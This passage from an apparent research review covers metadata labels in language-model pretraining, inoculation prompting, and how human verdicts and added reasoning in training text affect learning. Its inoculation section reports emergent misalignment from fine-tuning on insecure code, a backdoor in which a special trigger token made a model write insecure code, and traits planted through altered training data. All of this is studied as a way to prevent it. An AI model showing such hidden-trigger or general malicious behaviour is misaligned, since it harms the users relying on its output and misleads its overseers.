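Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well (56.7), so the label didn't need to be meaningful as long as documents from the same address shared it. Two- or three-word topics written by another language model gave 56.6, and using only the last part of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or may organise what it learns by source, but they don't test which explanation is right.

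Developers already use such labels at large scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose training documents begin with their content type, language, domain and source. The model first learns to predict these labels as well as the text. Later in training, the developers leave the labels out of the loss, on the hypothesis that the model has by then learned to use them.

### A test with artificial grammars

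Nobody knows exactly what a model should infer from a web document, so in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated text from artificial grammars. Each grammar replaces a starting symbol with two or three others, replaces each of those with two or three more, and so on for five rounds, producing a sequence of 32 to 243 symbols.

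Each round has two versions of its rules. A might become 00 or 111 in one version, and 01 or 110 in the other. For each round, one version is chosen at random and used for the whole sequence, so five choices give 32 possible grammars. These choices are the hidden state, and each label identifies one of them.

Higuchi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with labels for none, one, three or all five of the choices. They masked every label in half of the training sequences and computed the loss only on the text. At test time, they masked every label and gave each model the start of a sequence to complete. A completion counted as correct if the combined rules could produce the whole sequence, even by mixing both versions of a round.

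| Labels in training | Prompt of 1 symbol | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

After five symbols, the model trained without labels was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the model trained with three labels and zero for the model trained with five. By 25 symbols, the models trained with labels had caught up, and those trained with one or three labels were slightly ahead.

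Higuchi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained linear probes to read the five choices from the activations. After five symbols, the probes did no better than chance on models trained with three or five labels, but they did better on the model trained without labels. Most of this gap had closed after 50 to 100 symbols.

Their explanation uses the same sum as the "flour" example. To continue a text x with y, a model has to infer the choices j, p(j | x), and then continue the text given those choices, p(y | x, j). Labelled sequences train only the second skill, so a model trained with labels should be better at continuing a text once the choices are clear, and worse at inferring them. A long prompt makes the choices easy to infer, so the weakness no longer affects the continuation and the advantage remains.

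### Why masking half the labels was not enough

In the earlier linear case, masking half of the annotations slowed learning but eventually produced a model that worked without them. Higuchi and colleagues also masked half, yet performance on short prompts collapsed.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the linear result is about the loss. When tested without labels, all the models had almost the same loss, even at individual positions, as the linear result predicts for masking. At position five, the loss was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the model trained with five labels. The harm appeared in whether a linear probe could read the hidden choices and whether a long completion was correct from start to finish, which the loss doesn't directly measure.

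Because the losses are equal, further training also has little error signal to repair the damage. Early positions contribute little to the loss anyway. In a sequence of 100 symbols, the first ten contribute about a tenth of the loss, and the model has to infer the choices only in the masked half of the sequences.

The equal losses are hard to reconcile with Higuchi and colleagues' explanation. If label-trained models were much worse at inferring the choices from five symbols, their next-symbol predictions should also be worse at that point. Higuchi and colleagues reply that better continuation cancels out worse inference, but it would be surprising if the two canceled so exactly at every position they measured.

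The fall from 0.81 to zero after five symbols may exaggerate the difference in what the models had learned. After one symbol, the model with one label averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.40, which is what one perfect run and four complete failures would give. Each model may therefore have produced much the same completion every time. If that also happened after five symbols, a tiny change in probabilities could have turned nearly all of a model's answers from right to wrong. The probe results don't depend on completions, so they are better evidence of weaker inference.

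Placing the labels after the text would train the model to infer them directly. Higuchi and colleagues did not try this, but others have tried it with web text.

### Which labels help, and where

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They left the label blank on a random 10 percent of the text. The table gives average scores on nine tests, run without labels, for prompts with only the question and for prompts that also had five worked examples.

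| Label in training | Question only | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| MeCo | 46.2 | 46.7 |

With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained on addresses reached the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens, 40 percent fewer than the ordinary model used. With only the question, it had almost no advantage. All four label-trained models in the table did better with the longer prompts, while the ordinary model didn't, as one would expect from the grammar study. But a model trained with all three kinds of label at once did slightly worse with the longer prompts. The differences are also about a point or less, and they may not be due to prompt length, since worked examples do more than lengthen a prompt.

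These results also failed to reproduce MeCo's gain. Fan and colleagues suggest that the different data, models and test software may be responsible.

In the follow-up *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) added more detailed labels and also tried placing labels after the text. The coarse quality score is a whole number from 3 to 5, and the fine one has two digits. The coarse topic label has 576 possible values, and the fine one is free text written by a language model. Labels placed before the text were left out of the loss, while those placed after it were extra prediction targets. An ordinary model scored 46.7.

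| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Only the detailed labels helped when placed before the text. The fine quality score reduced the amount of training text needed by 40 percent, and the fine topic label reduced it by 20 percent. The best labels placed after the text reduced it by about 20 percent.

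When placed after the text, the fine-grained quality score helped less than the coarse one, even though the model learned to predict it accurately. Probing showed that this model encoded document quality slightly better but topic worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model specialised too much in predicting the score. If so, the extra target competed with the main task.

Some of the benefit may not come from the information in the labels. Placing the same five new tokens before every document raised the score to 47.1, though a pair of empty markers had no effect. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to the five tokens varied with the quality of the document, so the model may have used them to store its own estimate of that quality.

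A faster fall in training loss isn't good evidence of learning. The last part of a web address often summarises the page, so the model can lower its loss by copying words from it. Full addresses reduced the loss faster than any other label, but the opening "https" alone also made the loss fall faster, and it didn't improve test scores.

The follow-up also used probes to predict a document's quality, topic and author from its first 100 tokens. The probes did worst on the model trained without labels, the reverse of the grammar result for short prompts. But 100 tokens may be long enough for the disadvantage of training with labels to disappear, as it largely did in the grammars. Repeating the probes after 5 or 10 tokens would be a more direct test.

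Labels are easier to justify if they will also be available when the model is used. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles preceded by their address, country and continent. They then asked the models questions whose answers vary by country, such as which agency publishes the census. The label supplies the country, which can't be determined from the question.

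The test compared pairs of countries and counted how often a model favoured the right answer for both. When the prompt named the country, a model with 1 billion parameters did this for 6.04 percent of pairs if trained without labels and 7.78 percent if trained with them. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 21.36 and 24.13 percent. Using a larger model helped far more than adding labels. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the address alone gave nearly all the improvement in predicting text, and that labels couldn't make up for leaving a continent out of the training data.

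### Quality tags

A label can also record how good a text is. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues put a score before the training text, using a reward model, which learns to predict human preferences. As Gao and colleagues explain, a user can then ask for better text by putting a high score in the prompt. The language model still learns from bad text, but it can associate the bad qualities with the low score.

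Training with tags doesn't guarantee that the model behaves well without one, since untagged text could be of any quality. But Higuchi and colleagues report that Korbak and colleagues' method reduced toxic output even when the prompt had no tag.

Addresses can serve as quality tags too. Gao and colleagues' MeCo model scored 60.9 percent on common-sense questions when the address of a trivia site came before them, 54.7 percent with no address, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's address in the prompt made toxic output less likely, and the effect was stronger for the MeCo model than for an ordinary one.

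*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) applies the idea to single tokens. It replaces some tokens in the training text with wrong ones and compares two ways of using a list of their positions. Leaving the wrong tokens out of the loss recovered none of the damage from predictable replacements. Keeping them in the loss but adding a flag that marked them as unreliable recovered about 40 percent of it. The wrong tokens did more harm as context for later predictions than as targets, and only the flag let the model treat that context differently. Both methods used a perfect list of the errors, which isn't available for real training text.

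### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses explaining away, mentioned earlier. The label is an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, and the developer removes the instruction after fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* describes a simple test with mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered new questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. When the Spanish training examples came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model reliably answered in French. Adding the matching instruction to the French examples had the opposite effect.

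The same study applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the general misbehaviour for three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described the general trait rather than the narrow one.

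A further test used a hidden trigger. The data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code with a special token in the request and 6,000 of secure code without it. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that misbehaved when the token was present. An instruction saying that the assistant was evil only when the request contained "an unusual token" largely prevented this, so the developer didn't need to know which token was the trigger. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

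Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express the effect as a formula. Let π₀ be the model before training, x the request and y the response. The part of the response that the instruction explains is

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, instruction) − log π₀(y | x)

Fine-tuning on responses with distribution q is equivalent to giving each response a reward of r = β log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], where β sets the scale. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on y, training under the instruction leaves a reward of

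r − βA(x, y)

Suppose the original model gives a certain Spanish answer with a probability of 0.1 percent without the instruction and 10 percent with it, and the answer's probability in the training data is 20 percent. With β = 1, the reward without the instruction is log 200, or about 5.3. The instruction already makes the answer 100 times more likely, so including it reduces the reward to log 2, or about 0.7. Training then puts much less pressure on the model to make Spanish more likely.

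The formula gives the size of the remaining training signal, but it doesn't establish what the model learns from that signal. The model could still learn to show the trait whenever it sees the instruction. A would then measure how much less the model has to learn, not how the trait depends on the prompt.

If the instruction doesn't make the trait more likely in the original model, A is zero and inoculation should fail. *Inoculation Prompting* tested this by first teaching a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish, then fine-tuning it on answers in Spanish written in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" also inoculated against capitals, but more weakly, for reasons that remain unclear.

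*Inoculation Adapters* found that inoculation prompting was among the worst methods tested when no instruction could bring out the unwanted trait, such as answering in a cipher the model didn't know. Inoculation prompting also has only a weak effect on base models, which have finished pretraining but haven't learned to follow instructions. The paper's alternative first trains the trait into an adapter, a small removable set of weights, and keeps the adapter attached while the model learns the rest.

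Bhalla and colleagues also tried inoculation in a more realistic training process. They planted five traits in an 8-billion-parameter model by altering 5 percent of its training examples. One trait was talking about goblins, which the model did in half of its answers on one set of tests after training. Inoculation substantially reduced the planted traits, as did two related methods: pushing the model's activations towards the trait during training, and subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. Removing the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits such as formality.

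The main weakness of inoculation is that the model can keep the trait and tie it to the instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a system prompt about writing code could still bring out general misbehaviour, even though that prompt was never used in training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that harmless prompts can do the same if they resemble the inoculation instruction. It also cites a case in which inoculation suppressed a trait the developers wanted. Its method keeps a small set of clean examples under ordinary prompts, so the model also learns how to behave without the instruction.

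*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) points out that anyone can type an instruction written in ordinary English, so it replaces the instruction with a new token. It first trains only this token, on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait, and then uses it as the label during fine-tuning. The developer removes the token before release so that users can't type it.

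## Human verdicts in pretraining text

Developers prepend labels to training documents, but the documents also contain labels that people wrote for other readers. A verdict is a person's written conclusion, such as a rating, a ruling, a diagnosis or a judgement that an argument fails. When the same document contains the evidence for the verdict, the verdict may be a derived annotation.

Other verdicts add information that isn't in the text being judged. A film review doesn't contain the film, and its star rating depends partly on the reviewer's taste. A verdict on a mathematical proof is a simpler example because the proof's text determines whether it is valid.

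### Position, reasons and repetition

Suppose someone claims that n² = 3n implies n = 3, and gives the proof "divide both sides by n". A referee rejects the proof because n could be 0. What a model can learn from this verdict depends on whether the verdict comes before or after the proof, whether the text gives the referee's reasons, and whether the verdict appears once or in many documents. The table shows what next-token prediction rewards in each case.

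| Order of the text | Verdict appears once | Many documents repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, verdict | Checking the proof, or spotting signs that often go with failure | Recognising the proof and recalling its verdict |
| Proof, reasons, verdict | Finding the error, then drawing the conclusion from it | Recalling the usual explanation |
| Verdict, proof | Knowing how often proofs fail, then predicting what a failed proof looks like | Recalling the verdict from the title, then reciting the proof |
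| Verdict, proof, reasons | Finding an error already known to be there | Recalling where the error is |

Suppose half of all refereed proofs fail. If the verdict comes after the proof in the text, a model that doesn't check the proof has a loss of 1 bit on the verdict, and checking can reduce this to zero. If the referee also names the faulty line in a proof of 16 lines, finding the error can reduce the loss by up to another 4 bits (log₂ 16). Checking therefore lowers the loss more when referees give reasons, and the model can also learn from those reasons how to check.

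If a document gives the verdict before the evidence, checking the evidence can't reduce the model's loss on the verdict. If a thousand documents repeat the verdict, memorizing it reduces the loss as much as checking would. A verdict at the end of a document can also influence how the evidence before it is written, as when a court writes up the facts after deciding the case.

### The argument against verdict-rich text

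One argument holds that text full of verdicts weakens a model's own judgement. It has three premises:

1. Verdicts are common in pretraining text.
2. A model can recall a verdict more easily than it can derive one.
3. Once the model recalls the verdict, little error remains to train the derivation.

This is explaining away, except that the annotation comes from the model's memory and not from its input.

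*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the first premise. It describes web text as the compressed result of human thought, with most of the reasoning left out. But it doesn't count verdicts, and a large number of them would not be enough for the argument. The argument depends on how often documents repeat verdicts on the same cases, because a model can recall a verdict on a particular case only if it has seen that verdict before.

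Natural text may also contain too few conclusions for a model to learn how to derive them. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that natural text often includes few of the facts that follow from other facts.

### Recall and derivation in two-hop questions

Researchers can compare recall with derivation by using questions that link two facts. Suppose Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the invented city of Showing. A model can combine these facts to work out where Russ's spouse was born. If the training text also states that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, the model can recall the answer instead. That statement acts as the verdict, and the two basic facts are the evidence.

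Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about 693 couples. For 450 couples, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, both with and without the intermediate step. For the other 243, it included only the basic facts.

The models learned the basic facts and could usually combine them for the 243 couples if they first wrote the spouse's name. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, loss was about the same on the right answer as on a random one. Seeing 450 combined answers had not taught the models to combine facts about other couples without writing the spouse's name first.

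Accuracy rose above chance when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that seeing the facts together lets the model link Russ directly to Showing, which would be closer to recalling the answer than deriving it. They also cite evidence that memorized answers explain most, but not all, of earlier models' success on two-hop questions about real people and places.

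They also trained an intermediate layer to encode the spouse's name, as an extra target. The model learned to do this for the couples in its training questions but not for new ones, so it could meet the target without learning a general way to look up a spouse.

But models can sometimes combine facts they learned separately. When a model learned an invented fact, such as a person's favourite programming language, and already knew who created that language, it correctly answered about 20 percent of questions that required both facts, without writing out any steps. Balesni and colleagues don't know why this worked but combining two invented facts did not.

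### Adding conclusions to pretraining

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested the effect of putting combined facts in pretraining text. They trained small language models from random weights on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group, the text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. Some versions gave only the conclusion, while others also named the friend.

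The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of this group. The table gives accuracy on two-hop questions about the remaining quarter and about people whose biographies contained only basic facts. The models had to answer immediately.

| Combined facts in pretraining | People with combined facts | People with basic facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 54% | 1% |
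| Conclusion with the friend or enemy named | 2% | 2% |
| Both versions | 68% | 1% |
| Both versions, also written as database entries | 76% | 1% |

Bare conclusions helped the models answer directly, but only about people whose combined facts had appeared in pretraining. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. Conclusions that named the linking person didn't help on their own, though they might have if the models had been allowed to write that person's name before answering.

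These results support the premise that recall is easier than derivation. They don't show that recall damages derivation, because the models could not combine facts about other people even without the added conclusions, so there was no general ability to damage.

The combined facts made up 70 percent of the training mix, which left less room for basic facts and could also have made them harder to learn. When the database entries contained bare conclusions, accuracy on basic facts about the other people was 40 percent, compared with 97 percent when the entries contained basic facts. In a second model design, however, accuracy with the same bare conclusions was 99 percent.

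### When models rely on procedures

Models may rely less on recall when one procedure solves many problems. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated which training documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. A document's influence is the estimated change in an answer's log probability if the document were given more weight in training. The mathematical questions included simple arithmetic and finding the slope between two points, and the models wrote out their steps.

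The table shows how often the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents, out of 5 million.

| Model | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500, so the low figures for mathematics don't simply mean that the documents lacked the answers. Documents that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence others, and many of the most influential ones contained a formula or code for calculating slopes.

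The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so rare documents containing the answers could still matter, though the researchers think this is unlikely for such simple calculations. In related work, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that training on data generated by explicit algorithms improved particular reasoning skills.

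A model can judge a famous failed proof by recalling the verdict on it, but judging a proof can also mean applying a procedure that works on many proofs, such as checking for division by zero.

### Whether recall removes the pressure to derive

The third premise holds only for cases the model has memorized. If the model can't check a new proof, it will still have prediction error on the verdict. When a verdict comes after its evidence, the model is trained to predict the verdict from that evidence, and memorizing a large collection of different verdicts may be harder than learning a general procedure.

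Research on grokking, in which a model starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data, supports this counterargument. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes the ratio of inferred facts to basic facts as the main factor in how quickly grokking happens. With 18 inferred facts for every basic fact, memorizing them all takes much more storage than learning the basic facts and a rule for combining them.

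In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tested this with facts from Wikipedia. Their original data had about one inferred fact for every two basic facts. They used a language model to generate more of both, then trained a small transformer for up to about 300,000 steps. The table gives accuracy on conclusions that required basic facts that were never combined in training.

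| Task | Inferred facts per basic fact, after adding data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two things, such as whether two places are in the same country | 8 | 59% | 96% |
| Following a chain of facts, such as the birth year of someone's spouse | 6.25 | 3% | 7% |

More conclusions apparently taught the model to compare facts but not to follow a chain. The model scored 93 percent on chains built from facts it had practised combining, so it had learned something narrower than the general rule. The comparison result doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio, because Abramov and colleagues also increased the number of basic facts from 120 to 1,000. The improvement was modest when they used full paragraphs instead of short statements.

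In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that small models could learn to combine two, three or four facts without writing any steps, given enough data. The amount of data needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, though starting with easier examples reduced it. If the same is true of human judgements, verdicts without reasoning could teach a model to make simple checks but would be an inefficient way to teach long arguments.

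### What larger models can derive

Larger models can answer some questions whose answers are unlikely to appear in any document. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall that the atomic number is 37 and then identify the 1937 winner, without writing out any steps.

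| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent. The results for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers 1 to 300, which gave the models more computation without any useful text. Without the numbers, Gemini scored 46 percent on two-step questions. Gemini's results are less certain because its reasoning mode couldn't be fully switched off, so some answers may have involved hidden written steps. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

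These scores show that a model trained on ordinary text, including its verdicts, can still learn to derive answers. We can't tell from them whether the verdicts helped or hindered that learning, because the models also differ in size, data and later training.

Ordinary pretraining can be a slow way to learn this skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then asked about a birth year. No model reliably beat the 33.3 percent accuracy expected from guessing.

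### Testing the argument directly

Karmim and colleagues tested only one ratio of basic to combined facts, and Abramov and colleagues changed the number of basic facts along with the ratio. Neither experiment varied the share of human verdicts in natural text. Any claim that pretraining on text with many human verdicts weakens or strengthens a large model's judgement is therefore an inference from smaller, more artificial settings.

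A direct test could use documents that contain both proofs and referees' verdicts. Researchers would train otherwise identical models on versions that keep none, half or all of the verdicts, replacing each removed verdict with neutral text of the same length. They would then ask the models to judge new proofs, both immediately and after writing out their reasoning.

An experiment would need to vary the repetition of verdicts separately from their position. If the argument against verdicts is right, many copies of a few verdicts should make the model's judgement worse, whereas under the opposing argument, different verdicts, each placed after its proof, should improve it. Both arguments could be right, and then the total number of verdicts would be a poor guide to their effect.

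### Reconstructing the missing reasoning

Developers can also keep the verdicts and add the reasoning that the original writers left out. Ruan and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini read passages of mathematical web text and write the background knowledge and reasoning behind them. They call these additions latent thoughts.

They then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters, placing each thought before its passage about half the time and after it otherwise. Putting the thought first trains the model to reason towards the text, while putting it after trains the model to work out the reasoning behind the text. Each model in the table had a training budget of 8 billion tokens. MATH is a set of competition problems.

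| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of web text, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Web text rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Thoughts paired with their own passages | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The model trained on paired thoughts did better than one trained on much more original text. On MATH, most of the gain remained when the thoughts appeared with unrelated passages, so much of it probably came from practice with written reasoning. Pairing mattered more on GSM8K. (The unpaired version also removed the markers that separated thoughts from ordinary text, so pairing may not explain the whole difference.)

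Part of the gain could also come from GPT-4o-mini's greater ability, as in distillation. To reduce this dependence, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's thoughts only for an initial 240 million tokens of text, then had the small model write its own. For each passage x, the model wrote four candidate thoughts and gave each thought z a weight of

w = p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x)

Here p(z) is the thought's probability before the model processes the passage, and q(z | x) is its probability afterwards. The method samples a thought with probability proportional to its weight.

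In the proof example, suppose the passage is "The proof fails." The thought "n could be 0" might have p(z) = 0.01, p(x | z) = 0.5 and q(z | x) = 0.02, which gives a weight of 0.25. For the thought "the referee will reject this", the same quantities might be 0.001, 0.9 and 0.03, for a weight of 0.03. With only these two candidates, the method would pick "n could be 0" about 89 percent of the time. The verdict is more likely given the other thought, but the model would be unlikely to produce that thought without seeing the verdict first.

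The model's MATH scores improved over three rounds of writing thoughts and training on them. So it could benefit from reconstructed reasoning that it wrote itself, although it needed a stronger model to get started.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, 2025) tried a simpler method on a larger scale. They had an existing model write an expert's analysis of each document and appended it to the text. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with the analyses and one without.

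| Test | Ordinary text | With analyses |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.2% | 50.1% |
| MATH | 9.1% | 21.8% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 26.2% | 46.7% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 66.5% | 75.0% |

The ordinary model saw about three times as many original documents, so the analyses helped more than the text they replaced. Wang and colleagues motivate the method with a mathematical answer, 890, that takes several steps to derive, so a model might only be able to memorize it. But since the analysis follows the document, the model still has to predict 890 before the explanation appears. The analysis is an extra training target that may teach the model to derive similar answers elsewhere.

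The prompts for every test except BoolQ asked for written reasoning, which favours a model trained on it. The analyses may also pass on skills from the model that wrote them. The results are good evidence that adding reasoning to pretraining text is useful, but they don't show that bare verdicts were harmful.

Newer methods insert reasoning more selectively. *REER-PT* (2026) looks for places where an explanation would help and checks whether the explanation makes the following text easier to predict. This raised scores on several knowledge and reasoning tests by up to 2.07 percentage points. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has a teacher model insert thoughts at suitable points in a document. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) applies the idea to whole software projects, reconstructing the plan, the order in which a programmer might have written the files, and the tool use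 along the way.
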